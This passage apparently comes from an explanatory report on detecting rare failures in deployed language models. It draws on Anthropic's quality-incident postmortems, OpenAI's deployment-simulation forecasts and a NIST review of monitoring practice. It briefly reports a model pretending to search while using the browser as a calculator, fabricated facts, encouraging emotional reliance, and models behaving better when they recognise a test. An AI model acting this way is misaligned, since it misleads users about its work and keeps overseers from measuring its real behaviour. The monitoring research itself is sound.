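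The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The third fault came from a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Under certain conditions on the server, it removed the most likely next token from consideration, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this fault until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing the underlying problem was fixed.

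#### Why the evaluations missed them

Anthropic tested changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and released them to small groups of users first. These steps missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

The share of requests affected by the first fault helps to explain this. The report gives no accuracy figures, so suppose the system normally gets 90% of requests right but only 70% of those that reach the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, overall accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points, and detecting that with 80% power takes about 440,000 scored outputs per window. If 16% are affected, about 1,200 are enough. Comparing the two kinds of server directly takes fewer than 50 outputs from each. Operators should therefore record which server, chip and software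 version produced each output, and compare those groups as well as the totals.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the increase with the server change made that day. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback.

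Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that better separate working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. That test resembles an exceedance count with a baseline close to zero, where changes are easiest to detect. If stray Thai characters never normally appear in English answers, then by the rule of three, 30,000 answers are usually enough to reveal a fault that inserts them into 1 answer in 10,000.

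### Three product changes in 2026

Seven months later, complaints about Claude Code again led to an investigation. This time, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the causes were three changes to the products built around the models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
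- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of answers. It removed the instruction on 20 April because coding quality had suffered.

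Anthropic does not report what share of traffic any of the changes affected. Its evaluations did not reproduce the users' complaints at first, for different reasons in each case. Internal tests of the first change had shown slightly lower intelligence, which Anthropic accepted in return for shorter waits. That change was the reverse of the running example, since it removed some extremely long delays but slightly lowered average quality.

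The deletion bug passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so finding the cause took more than a week. Several weeks of testing found no problem with the length limit. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop of that size is easy to miss because detecting a fall from 80% to 77% correct takes about 2,300 questions per version if the two versions answer different questions.

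Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users made the diagnosis possible. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an unusually thorough example, an independent audit of 6,852 session files. The audit found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, though Anthropic's report does not confirm every claim in the audit.

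Most of Anthropic's remedies apply before a release or during its early days. The company now runs a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and tests the effect of each line. It promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might reduce intelligence, and said more of its staff would use the same version as the public.

#### How far the two reports go

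Neither report gives the distribution of severity before or during the faults, so neither can show that average severity stayed the same or that a tail test would have detected the faults sooner. The average probably changed, because a fault that makes some answers worse and none better must raise mean severity, even if the rise is too small for the operator to notice.

Complaints also revealed both incidents, but they are a poor measure of the tail. Users can see stray Thai characters and complain about them, but a wrong drug dose in a fluent answer may produce no complaint. Automated use makes this worse. One user quoted by InfoQ warned that a drop in quality inside a pipeline may go unnoticed until several tasks later. The number of complaints also depends on how many people use the system and what they have read about it, so an operator can't convert it into an exceedance rate.

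Failed requests are much easier to monitor than poor answers because the server records an error. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 8 November, and *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dated 27 November, both use "degraded performance" to mean an elevated rate of errors on requests. Anthropic deployed a fix for the second problem six minutes after its first public update. Neither notice mentions the quality of the answers users did receive.

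### Replaying real conversations at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has tried to forecast misbehaviour before a new model reaches users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the previous model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
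3. Have a third model check each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment or inventing the results of a tool.
4. Use the share of flagged answers as the forecast. After the release, run the same checks on real traffic and compare.

This is a form of fixed-prompt replay that uses prompts from recent users. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

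The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the production data. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

#### Did the rate go up or down?

The study compared the forecasts with results from difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past, which OpenAI already used in release decisions. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). These cases come from three releases and cover only forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, because the difficult prompts do not test for the other kinds of misbehaviour.

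The gap between simulation and the difficult prompts rests on five cases in which simulation gave the right prediction and the difficult prompts gave the wrong one. Three of the five concern extremist content, where neither the old nor the new model gave an unsafe answer to the difficult prompts. Williams and colleagues counted these ties as wrong predictions. That is fair, because a test with no failures in either version can't reveal a change, but the count reflects the small number of failures in the test more than any misleading result.

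Simulation also produced few extremist answers. Its rates were 0.8 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 1.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, or about two and three answers in a simulation of 200,000 conversations. The forecast got the direction of the change right, but with so few answers, chance could easily have reversed the predicted direction.

#### How large were the errors?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. The errors themselves have a heavy tail. For GPT-5.4, five of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of 2, and all five were too low:

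| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claims of real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |

The first forecast was too low by a factor of 21. In three of the five rows, an operator who compared the forecast with the previous model's actual rate would have expected the misbehaviour to become less common, but it became more common. Comparing simulated rates for both models is safer because some of the simulation's errors cancel. Williams and colleagues did this when they predicted whether rates would rise or fall.

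To find the source of the errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same, any difference from its real rates must have come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without simulation error, the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5. Collecting more conversations would not have helped, because the error comes from how the simulation produces answers.

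#### The previous rate as a forecast

A much simpler forecast is that each category's rate will stay the same as the previous model's. Simulation was closer to the true rate than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. An operator doesn't know in advance which categories will change that much, so the method is more useful as a warning of large changes than as a general estimate.

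The evidence that simulation forecasts better than the difficult prompts is also weaker for exact rates than for directions. Simulation came closer to the actual rate in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues decline to call this a confirmation because they corrected an error in the competing forecast after seeing the results.

#### The rarest failures it can measure

OpenAI estimates that the method can measure rates down to about 1 in 200,000 messages. The disasters in the running example occur well above that rate. In 200,000 answers, there would be about 20 before the change and 100 after it, and chance would hardly affect a comparison of counts that large. The method's usual error would also be too small to hide the fivefold rise, but an error as large as the one for the browser trick could hide it.

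New kinds of misbehaviour are harder to find because nobody has written a check for them. With about 700,000 production conversations, Williams and colleagues claim they can rule out only new kinds that occur more often than about 1 in 35,000, and only if their automated search detects anything that occurs at least ten times. The search found no new kinds in GPT-5.4. It would have found the browser trick before the release of GPT-5.1, the model where it first appeared, but that is only one example, and the fault was fairly common. For much rarer failures, they suggest the kind of weighted sampling that rare-event estimators use.

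Ordinary tests can make a model's error tail look too light, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use. The method seems to avoid this problem. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the examples from each group of traditional evaluations.

#### What the rates show about the tail

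The production rates come closer to the running example than anything in Anthropic's reports. Assuming no answer fell into more than one category, the share of answers free of all 20 kinds of misbehaviour fell from 98.8% with GPT-5.2 to 98.6% with GPT-5.4. An operator who followed only that share could easily have missed that extremist content became about five times as common over the same period.

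Still, the total number of flagged answers rose by about a fifth, so this is not a case of an unchanged average. The study also gives no severity score with which to calculate a mean. The rates depend on the model that does the checking, too. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 100,000 as extremist, the rate measured for GPT-5.2 would more than double.

The baseline was also unstable. In the typical category, the weekly rate varied more during one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, although the largest changes occurred between models. Williams and colleagues point out that OpenAI also changed system prompts during this time, so not all of the variation is due to users. A monitor that used a single week's rate as a constant baseline would raise many false alarms.

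### The state of monitoring practice

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 250 participants to find out how organizations monitor AI systems. NIST, the US standards agency, published their findings in March 2026 as *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4). They conclude that best practices and validated methods are still "nascent". Their evidence ends in mid-2025, before either of Anthropic's incidents, so some practices may have improved since.

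Participants had trouble with the first steps of any test described in the earlier sections. They asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, how to tell when a model has become stale, and how large a deviation should trigger a review. They also lacked reliable labels, which are often late, too expensive or unavailable. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. However, the evidence on drift is limited to two questions from participants and the paper by Dolin and colleagues on clinical models.

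Some of the other difficulties participants described match Anthropic's experience. They expected most users to ignore automated requests for feedback, so the answers would come mainly from unhappy users. They also worried that inspecting a system's logs could invade users' privacy. Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, such as security and whether the system still works as intended. None of the six is specifically about the worst outputs, though several could include them.

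Some companies already use parts of a tail monitor on products other than language models. To track rare events in live traffic, Netflix tests releases for long delays and Pinterest makes daily estimates of rule-breaking content.

A large developer may be able to sample enough answers. The production sample for GPT-5.4 covered about 700,000 conversations over two weeks, or 50,000 a day. At that rate, filling each window needed to detect the rise in disasters in the running example would take half a day if the checks made no mistakes, and two days if their specificity were 99.9%.
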